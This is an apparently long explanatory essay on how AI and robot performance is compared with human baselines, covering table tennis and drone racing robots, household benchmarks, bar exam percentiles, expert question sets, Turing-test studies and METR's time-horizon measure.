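Table tennis requires predicting a spinning ball and reacting to an opponent, so strong motors are not enough for a robot. Sony AI's robot Ace plays with an eight-jointed arm and nine cameras that locate the ball in three dimensions. Three further camera systems, with moving mirrors and telephoto lenses, follow the ball to measure its spin. A human player sees the ball from one side of the table and has to judge its spin from its flight and the opponent's stroke. *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (Robohub, 2026) reports that Ace returned over 75% of balls with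 spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* credits "superhuman perception" along with real-time control.

Ace played its first formal series in April 2025. Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), a press release on the paper in *Nature*, gives the results. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game. In December 2025, it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026).

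Later results come from Sony AI's own *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), which covers nine sessions against eight professionals between February and April 2026. In the four sessions with outside umpires, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, ranked 26th and 31st among women worldwide, but only half of its matches against one male professional and a third against another. The other five sessions were internal assessments. Ace won all its matches in three of them, three-quarters in another and none in the remaining one. Sony AI describes its opponents as having current or recent world rankings, and three of the eight had no ranking in April 2026.

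Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her opinion carries weight, but it rests on a single session, and novelty may have helped the robot. All eight professionals were new to Ace when they first played it, while Ace had trained on shots from earlier matches, including some against other professionals. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's expectations and mood but could read neither in a robot. KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers trained a program specifically to beat it. However, when one player returned for a second session after three weeks, Ace won all its matches, up from three-quarters in the first. A fairer test would give opponents recordings of Ace's play and several weeks to prepare.

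Ace improved impressively within a year, but Sony AI changed its body, sensors and software together. The company enlarged the neural networks, found new serves, and added a reward during training for moving early to where the ball would arrive. It also took more than 4 kg off the robot's base, fitted stronger motors in two joints, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Sony AI attributes the gains mostly to retraining. That may be right, but the company doesn't report tests that separate the effect of each change, such as running the new software on the old arm.

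### Drone races

Drone racing comes closer to a test of control alone, because people and AI systems can fly the same machine. Human pilots wear headsets that show video from a camera on the drone. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their system, Swift, against three human champions, using drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion. Each race was three laps of a course with seven gates.

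Swift estimates where the drone is by combining camera images of the gates with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A small neural network then turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The network learned by trial and error in a simulation, with rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping it in view.

Both sides prepared for this track. The pilots had a week of practice. Kaufmann and colleagues flew their drone around the track while a motion-capture system of outside cameras recorded its exact position. They used these data to correct the simulation and then trained the network further. During the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors.

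Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. A racer exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence. Swift's median lap took 5.52 seconds, compared with 5.76 for the quickest pilot, although pilots sometimes choose to fly a slower lap, which Swift never does.

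Although the drones were matched, Swift and the human pilots sensed and reacted differently. Swift's inertial sensor detected accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond, while expert pilots take about 220. At a peak speed of 22 metres per second, a drone flies about four metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. The pilots had the better camera, which provided 120 images per second to Swift's 30.

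Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with a gate or with the other drone. Human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, but Swift wasn't trained to recover from a crash. It also had no information about its opponent's position, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead. Its vision depended on the track looking as it had during training, and a change in the lighting could make the system fail.

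Later races removed the motion-capture system. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) describe in *On Your Own* how they built copies of their autonomous drone for the pilots, replacing the computer and camera with lead-filled dummies to keep the weight the same. The human won the race on their track, which used no outside tracking. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League then restricted the AI drones further, to a single camera and an inertial sensor. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their team from Delft University of Technology won the league's knockout tournament in April 2025. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* covers the next edition, in January 2026.

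| Races | Outside tracking | AI drone's onboard sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2022 | In preparation only | Stereo camera, inertial sensor | AI won 15 of 25 races |
| Bosello and colleagues, 2025 | None | Stereo camera, inertial sensor | Human won, with a best lap of 5.04 s against 5.60 s |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | None | One camera, inertial sensor | AI beat three human champions in a knockout |
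| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | None | One camera, inertial sensor | Human champion won 5–4 |

The Delft team's drone won three knockout races, but those wins show only that it got further than its opponents on the day, not that it was quicker. The official results give its times for the first two rounds, 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but list no finishing time for either pilot it beat, and no time for either side in the final. Its times show that it was certainly fast, since the two losing semi-finalists later raced each other and took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

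Bahnam and colleagues also found that their faster controllers were less reliable. Their most reliable one completed 88.4% of 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, slower than several of the human pilots. A team can therefore choose a slower drone that usually finishes or a faster one that finishes less often but wins when it does. The 2026 final was tied 4–4 when the AI drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and failed to recover, and the champion Minchan Kim won. On these results, the best AI drones are about level with champions on a track they have prepared for, and crashes decide many of the races.

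### Racing on an unfamiliar track

A champion pilot can also fly an unfamiliar course. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested whether racing *policies*, the trained networks that turn observations into commands, can do the same. Policies trained on a single track, as Swift's was, completed 0.0% of the unseen tracks, and many crashed immediately. Policies trained on varied tracks with the best earlier method completed 2.4%.

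Two small experiments by Green and colleagues suggest why. In the first, they added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, exactly on the line the drone already flew. The drone only had to continue as before, but it lost stability after the new gate and crashed. In the second, they moved a policy to a different track, and it turned the wrong way at the first gate because its old track had required that turn. These policies seem to have memorised one sequence of observations and actions, much as Atari agents can.

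Green and colleagues say that human pilots, including non-experts, can usually complete a new track on their first attempt without crashing. This is a general observation, not a baseline measured on the same tracks, but it would have to be very wrong to close a gap measured from zero.

Other recent work describes the same limit. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) notes that competition teams spend days to weeks on each configuration of track and equipment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) presents a policy that copes with randomly placed obstacles but fails on new track layouts.

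Swift's wins show only that it could beat champions on one track, in familiar light, after its developers had measured that track in detail. The pilots had practised there too, but they could also race well elsewhere. The race didn't test that skill, so the wins don't show that AI is better than champions at drone racing in general.

### Household tasks

Household work varies much more than a race track. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists among its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". The institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), repeats the figure and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

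The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 activities that simulated robots perform in simulated homes, so the report's own details don't support the word "real". The benchmark's designers chose the activities by asking people what they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 competition, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks in the held-out test and scored about 26% with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

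The highlights contrast the 12% with an 89.4% success rate on RLBench, another benchmark, as evidence of the gap between controlled settings and unpredictable homes. But both benchmarks are simulations. RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, and gives 100 demonstrations of each, so the difference between the scores has more to do with the length and variety of the tasks than with any gap between simulation and reality. Success in a real home could be lower than 12%, because simulators simplify how objects behave, or higher if the maker had tuned the product for a few chores.

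Lightning's record and the 12% fairly describe a field whose robots can outrun humans but are clumsy with their hands. The two results come from different systems, however. Honor built Lightning to run, and its half-marathon time is not evidence that it can or can't do laundry.

### What yearly gains can show

A series of results can be informative even when a single win isn't, because it doesn't depend on which people supply the baseline and it shows how fast engineers are solving a sport's problems. Bahnam and colleagues give top speeds for autonomous drone races of 0.6 metres per second in 2016 and 2.5 in 2019. Later in 2019, their university won a better-funded competition with a peak of 9.2. Swift reached about 22 in 2022, and the Delft drone about 28 in 2025. The tracks and drones changed, but no plausible difference between tracks explains a 46-fold increase.

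The half-marathon has fewer results to compare. The winning robot's time fell by more than two-thirds in a year. Part of that drop could come from the larger field, since the best of a hundred entrants will tend to beat the best of 21. The top three autonomous robots also all came from Honor, so the gain may reflect one company's progress more than that of robotics as a whole. Still, most of the robots failed to finish in 2025, and a year later at least four, including the remote-controlled one, ran the distance faster than any person ever had.

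Some of the engineering may be useful elsewhere. Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi expects liquid cooling and sturdier structures to find industrial uses, and compares the race's role to that of competitions in the early car industry. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, sees Ace as a significant step towards AI systems that can work in fast and uncertain surroundings. Fern is more sceptical, because it isn't obvious how winning a half-marathon translates into productivity. These views are compatible, because a better cooling system can help a factory robot whether or not the running robot that first used it could do factory work.

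Better training is also reducing the generalisation failure. Green and colleagues trained a policy on many generated tracks at once and replaced each track when the policy stopped improving on it. The policy completed 69.8% of unseen tracks when it received exact information about its position and the gates, and 60.8% when it worked mainly from camera images. The version with exact information also flew four human-designed tracks on a real drone without a failure. It was only 14.5% slower than policies that had each trained on a single track, so most of their speed did not depend on memorising a course. Moving gates and new kinds of obstacle remain untested.

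Robots already do some useful work outside contests. Stanford HAI reports that Figure AI's humanoid Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months at a BMW plant, and that Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. The factory job is repetitive, and the cars mostly operate in good weather with people available to take over remotely. Epoch AI assesses robots on specific tasks by their reliability, their speed relative to a person, their cost, and how well they transfer to new surroundings and objects. Lightning's time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds would cover only the speed measure.

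## Exams, expert question sets and imitation tests

An exam mark matters for what it predicts. American states require would-be lawyers to sit a two-day bar exam because they can't watch each candidate practise for years before licensing them. The exam covers a small part of the job, and it doesn't test whether candidates can calm an angry client, follow one case for eighteen months, or admit that they don't know the answer.

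Bar examiners can leave many of a lawyer's skills untested because almost all candidates have been to law school, and all have human memories and years of practice at dealing with people. A language model that passes the same exam lacks that background, so someone has to test it separately for those skills.

### How a test measures what it leaves out

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to AI systems with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Their argument uses a standard statistical model of a test:

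$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$, and $\xi$ is the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. If average ability is zero, $\alpha_i$ is the score an average test-taker gets on the item. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Test makers estimate these numbers from the answers of a large sample of people, throw out items with low loadings, and repeat until the total score is a good guide to $\xi$.

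Suppose a law exam has two questions worth 100 marks each. The first asks for a well-known rule, and the second asks the candidate to apply the law to a new client's problem. Human candidates average 50 on each question. Both questions have a loading of 10, so someone one unit above average in legal ability gets 60 on each, or 120 in total.

A language model that has read the answer to the first question thousands of times would get 70 on it whatever its legal ability, so the question has a loading of 0 for this model. If the second question works as it does for people, a model of average legal ability would get 50 on it, and its total would also be 120. The examiners would conclude from these totals that both the person and the model are one unit above average, but they should expect 60 from the person and 50 from the model on the next client's problem.

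The exam can also understate the model's ability. If the model always got 50 on the first question, so that only the loading differed from the human one, a total of 120 would mean that it got 70 on the second question and that its ability was two units above average.

Measurement invariance, under which equally able test-takers have the same distribution of scores in every group, rules out such errors. Sühr and colleagues write it as follows, with $F$ for the distribution and $g$ for the group:

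$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

A weaker version requires only that the loadings are equal.

One item in a personality questionnaire asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, and is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues found that in a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave the whole questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation, and no other trait explained more.

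That comparison shows how to test for invariance, but it is weak evidence that invariance fails. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person filling in the form on a hundred days than like a hundred people. The person's open-mindedness would hardly vary from day to day, so it couldn't explain much of the variation in the answers, and the loading would be low even for a good test. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable.

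In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treat each of 17 models as an individual. They gave the models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advising on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires were valid, models that gave more sexist answers would also write more sexist letters. But for both sexism and racism, models with worse questionnaire scores tended to behave slightly or even much better in the tasks.

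The models' scores on different questionnaires were related much as people's scores are. Rewording an item changed few answers, although reversing the order of the answer options changed many more. Models' answers to a human test can therefore look consistent without predicting what the models do.

Seventeen models is a small sample for estimating correlations, and attitude questionnaires are easy to criticise because test-takers only describe themselves. In an exam they do a piece of the work, and a correct answer to a legal question is useful whether a person or a model gives it. Exam marks should therefore predict a model's behaviour better than attitude scores do, at least on work that resembles the questions.

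### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use, and put this at about the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) examined which candidates GPT-4 was being compared with, and found that the percentile was close to the one he got from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and these repeat candidates score well below the usual candidate. Martínez also estimated the percentile for a score of 298 in other groups.

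| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | no estimate |
| Candidates at a recent July sitting | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam was defensible when the comparison was with February test-takers, but most readers would have taken it to mean that GPT-4 did better than nine lawyers in ten. The people who passed the exam are the relevant group for a comparison with lawyers, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group.

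Among those who passed, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile overall but the 15th on essays, so it must have done much better on the multiple-choice half. Adding the two halves together makes sense for people because candidates who are good at one are usually good at the other. This was not true of GPT-4, and its weaker half was the one that looks more like legal work. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in how the original testers had marked the essays, so the essay percentiles are less certain.

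Even a percentile against the right group doesn't show whether an exam measures the same thing in AI systems as in people. Sühr and colleagues worry that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust, and mention a judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Nothing suggests that those lawyers had read about exam results, but the example is still useful. People who know enough law to pass the bar exam very rarely make up precedents, so examiners never had to test for it.

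GPT-4 is long out of date, so its percentile doesn't show what current models can do. The dispute is worth remembering mainly because the same score of 298 came to be interpreted differently.

### Questions written for experts

As models began to pass student and professional exams, researchers wrote harder questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) created GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. Its most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, chosen because experts in the field had answered them correctly and most skilled people from other fields had got them wrong.

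The first experts are a poor baseline because their correct answers helped decide which questions went in. OpenAI later recruited other people with doctorates, who averaged about 70%. Its model o1 beat that figure in 2024, and the leading models scored above 90% by the end of 2025. These models answer short, closed questions in these sciences better than the experts did, but researchers rarely face questions with four options and a known answer in their work.

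Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected questions that the models could answer. The best model at the time of release scored below 10%.

Much of that low score was built in, because questions that the tested models could answer had been removed. The score therefore reflected the selection of questions more than the models' ability. The exam became more informative once developers tested models that had not been used to choose the questions. In November 2025, Google reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

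The score is also hard to compare with human performance, because neither an individual nor the whole group of contributors is much use as a baseline. The questions range from hummingbird anatomy to ancient Palmyrene inscriptions, so any one person would do badly. The contributors as a group would get close to 100%, since they wrote the answers.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

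The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found and addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no system could get credit for them, a score of 5% on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound problems, still far below 97.6%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI kept some back.

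Together, results on the three question sets are strong evidence that models quickly got better at hard questions with checkable answers. They don't show that the improvement extends to mathematics or science in general, because the questions must be short enough to mark and their writers must already know the answers.

### Saturation and faulty items

On a saturated benchmark, the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is best. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. A model that gets such questions right 95% of the time will usually score between 92% and 98% on the set, depending on luck. A new model that scores 96% may therefore be no better than an old one that scored 94%.

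Errors in an exam's answer key also distort scores. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless system scores about 95%. A system that scores 99% must have given most of the same wrong answers, which suggests that the key was in its training data. FutureHouse, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflict with published evidence. A flawless system could therefore score well below 100% on those questions, though nobody knows exactly how far below.

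A faulty benchmark can still be popular. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers use them, and ranks Humanity's Last Exam first. Usage accounts for much of that rank. The second-ranked benchmark, a programming test called SWE-Lancer, scores higher for separating models (0.998 against 0.661) but has only 3 recorded uses, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam.

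In subjects that involve judgement, wrong answers are harder to define. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* examines nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs, all of which give one official answer to each question. The researchers took 30 questions from each benchmark and collected about ten judgements per question from a total of 117 people online. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on a set of simple ethical questions.

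People agreed with the official answers least often on a set that asks whether a remark is supportive. They agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

People could average 69.7% even if every official answer were right, because a majority of about 70% could choose the official answer on every question. But on the supportiveness questions the average is below half, so most people must have disagreed with the official answer on at least one question. A model with a perfect score would disagree with most people on any such question. It would be *human-level* or better by the benchmark's scoring but not *human-like*, since a human-like model would share people's doubts, disagreements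 and typical mistakes. This is not a problem for a mathematics benchmark, because a model that copied human mistakes would be worse at mathematics.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, defends them despite such faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores mean little, an argument that Sühr and colleagues discuss. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the models' accuracy changed a lot but their order stayed the same.

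Sühr and colleagues accept Hardt's defence of leaderboard rankings for models trained on the same data. Rankings are less reliable when the training data differ, and a model and a person differ more in this respect than any two models do. Even if Hardt's defence is right, then, the human baseline's rank is the least reliable on the leaderboard.

An overall score can be misleading even when it is used only to compare models with each other. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's overall score a good deal by training it on legal questions, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent.

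### Imitation tests

An imitation test needs no answer key, because a judge decides what passes as human. In the game that Turing described in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to decide which is which. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, stresses that Turing regarded success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might be bad at pretending to be a person.

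Turing expected that by about 2000, computers would fool questioners at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 1952 he predicted that passing the test without any restrictions would take at least another hundred years. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges that it was human by claiming to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in a foreign language. The philosopher Markus Pantsar objects that this was unfair, since judges would expect weak English and gaps in knowledge from such a boy.

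*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego, describes a stricter version. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a machine at the same time, as in Turing's original game. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 56%. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

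Judges who couldn't tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. Llama was picked close to half the time, but GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time. The judges in GPT-4.5's games noticed some difference between the two conversations and mostly drew the wrong conclusion from it. The result depends as much on how people expect a stranger to sound online as on the model.

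The models' success also depended on their instructions. The researchers told them to adopt a persona, with a particular character and way of writing, partly so that they would make human mistakes. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* reports that without the persona, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36% and Llama's to 38%. Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. The researchers worked that out for them, much as people supply some of the skill when they write a harness for a game.

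Results for two other systems show that passing the test has little to do with ability. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed as human in 23% of its games, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o is far more capable, but it sounds like a helpful AI assistant, and judges in 2025 were familiar with that style.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, studied imitation on a much larger scale. They ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, which included captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation and moving the eyes across a picture. The judges saw a response and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers summarise the results with a measure they call detectability:

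$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(H \mid H) + p(M \mid M)\,\right]$$

Here $p(H \mid H)$ is the share of human responses that judges call human, and $p(M \mid M)$ is the share of machine responses they call machine. A detectability of 1 means judges are always right, and 0.5 means they do no better than guessing. Detectability was 0.57 for captions and conversations, and 0.53 for word associations. The vision tasks gave similar values.

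These judges read finished conversations. When Zhang and colleagues let judges ask their own questions in a live chat with a person and GPT-3.5, they were right every time. They could ask about family or feelings, provoke a refusal that no person would give, or notice how long a reply took. The researchers then switched to a Llama model with its safeguards turned off, and the judges began to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than current models. It is evidently far easier for a machine to pass as human when judges only read a transcript than when they can question it and try to expose it.

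Whether a machine is "indistinguishable" from a person also depends on the judge's training. Human judges recognised 46% of machine-written captions. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples recognised 83%, and was also slightly better than people at recognising human captions. The captions therefore differed in detectable ways that people weren't using. When the researchers trained the classifier on only the few examples on which people had received feedback, people outperformed it on captions.

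Chatbots make poor judges without such training. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models from 2025 each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner. The models called nearly every partner human. They correctly identified people in 123 of 140 tests, but recognised machines in only 3 of the 49 tests where the machine had minimal instructions to act human, and never when it had detailed ones. Detectability in the 49 tests works out at about 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

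When a judge mistakes a machine for a person, it shows that a similar judge, given the same time and freedom to ask questions, couldn't find or correctly interpret the differences. This matters a lot for fraud and fake accounts, since most people online have less time and are less suspicious than a judge. But the mistake is weak evidence about the machine's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the captioning model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on the usual measures of quality, but BLIP was better at imitating people.

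Philosophers have doubted for decades that good imitation shows thought. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes an imitation test by looking up each reply in a vast table. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written instructions. Researchers have also complained that the test is too easy, because judges are gullible, and too hard, because the machine has to lie while the person can be honest.

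Some proposed successors drop the deception or make it last longer. Pantsar would place an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members, and question the members after some time. Such a test would at least require the system to contribute something. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article that goes further and rejects the question of whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a person.

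### The case for judging models as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think this caution has gone too far. In their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they argue that we accept other people as intelligent because of what they say and do, and that by the same standard current language models are generally intelligent. Their fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

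ZDNet Korea, in a summary written with the help of AI tools, summarizes the argument that general intelligence means having cognitive abilities that are broad and deep enough. A child, an ordinary adult and Einstein all have it, in different amounts and with different strengths. It doesn't require perfection, since a physicist can have it without matching Einstein. It also doesn't require every ability. Nobody calls people unintelligent because they can't control eight arms separately, as an octopus can, or see some of the light that many insects see. General intelligence doesn't require a humanlike brain or superhuman results either.

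Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the first as basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second as gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that current models meet the first two levels and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, because hardly anyone meets it.

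Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. The best known is that language models are parrots that recombine their training data. They reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training on code improves their reasoning in other areas. Sceptics keep predicting that models will fail at the next task, and when the models succeed, the sceptics predict failure at the one after that.

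A language model can describe what would happen to a glass and to a pillow dropped on a tiled floor. This answers the objection that these systems have no model of the world, because having one just means being able to say what would happen if things were different. They also now train on images, so the objection that they only know words fails too. Lack of a body shouldn't count against them, because we would happily call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. They don't set their own goals, but an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent. Autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question.

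Most of these replies are good, and the comment is right that several of the objections rest on demands we wouldn't make of a person. Its weak point is the claim that we make the same inference about people. When a stranger explains a proof well, we conclude that she can probably also plan a trip, partly because we know that she is a person. With a language model, we have only the explanation, and another possible source for it is the huge amount of training text, which includes explanations of proofs.

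Chen and colleagues' best answer is the breadth of their evidence. Invariance matters when someone infers untested skills from tested ones, and the more skills people test directly, the less they have to infer. Their point about code also helps, because if training on one skill improves others, then skills are linked in models too, even if the links differ from those in people.

However, the comment's examples are mostly tasks that people find hard and that examiners can mark. In March 2026, a month after the comment appeared, the ARC Prize Foundation tested something else with new games. Members of the public succeeded at them, but the leading models failed almost completely. Such a failure would be very surprising in a person with a gold medal in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra had largely closed the gap by September, so the limit was not permanent. But anyone who had predicted the March results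 in February by reasoning about the models as they would about a person would have been badly wrong.

The invariance objection also applies when a model scores badly. A person who did worse than ELIZA at seeming human would have something seriously wrong with them, but GPT-4o's score of 21%, which was lower than ELIZA's, isn't evidence of a similar problem in the model.

Chen and colleagues could reply that general intelligence doesn't require every ability, so a failure at new games doesn't count against it. That is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less useful, because calling a system generally intelligent doesn't help to predict how it will do on an untested task if it may have a gap anywhere. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that many readers associate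 with a machine that can do almost any intellectual work. The evidence supports the first description much better than the second. A law firm that wants to give a model its clients' cases needs something closer to the second, and the way to get evidence for that is to test the model on cases.

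## Scales that use human effort or the human population as a unit

A law firm can test a model on its own cases, but to predict how the model will do on the next one, the firm also needs to know how hard that case is. Some researchers therefore use people to measure a task's difficulty, instead of asking whether a system beats people at it. They then look for the difficulty at which the system starts to fail.

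Romero and colleagues compare this kind of scale with horsepower, which uses the horse only as a unit. A buyer can use an engine's horsepower to work out what it will drive, but a rating of 100 horsepower doesn't mean the engine has beaten a hundred horses in a contest.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

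Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

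They then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

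$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is one half.

The method puts very different systems on one scale. Most benchmarks are either far too hard for an old model or trivial for a new one, but Kwa and colleagues could give GPT-2 (2019) a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) one of 110 minutes. Researchers can also use the curve to predict how often a model will complete a similar task of any given length, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the model beats contractors.

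### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover its curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. From 27 minutes to 289 minutes is a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore

$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41 \text{ per doubling of task length}$$

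Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.41}$, or about two-thirds. A task twice as long as the horizon therefore has odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance of success. On this curve, the model would fail 29% of the tasks that take a person one hour and complete 22% of those that take a 40-hour working week.

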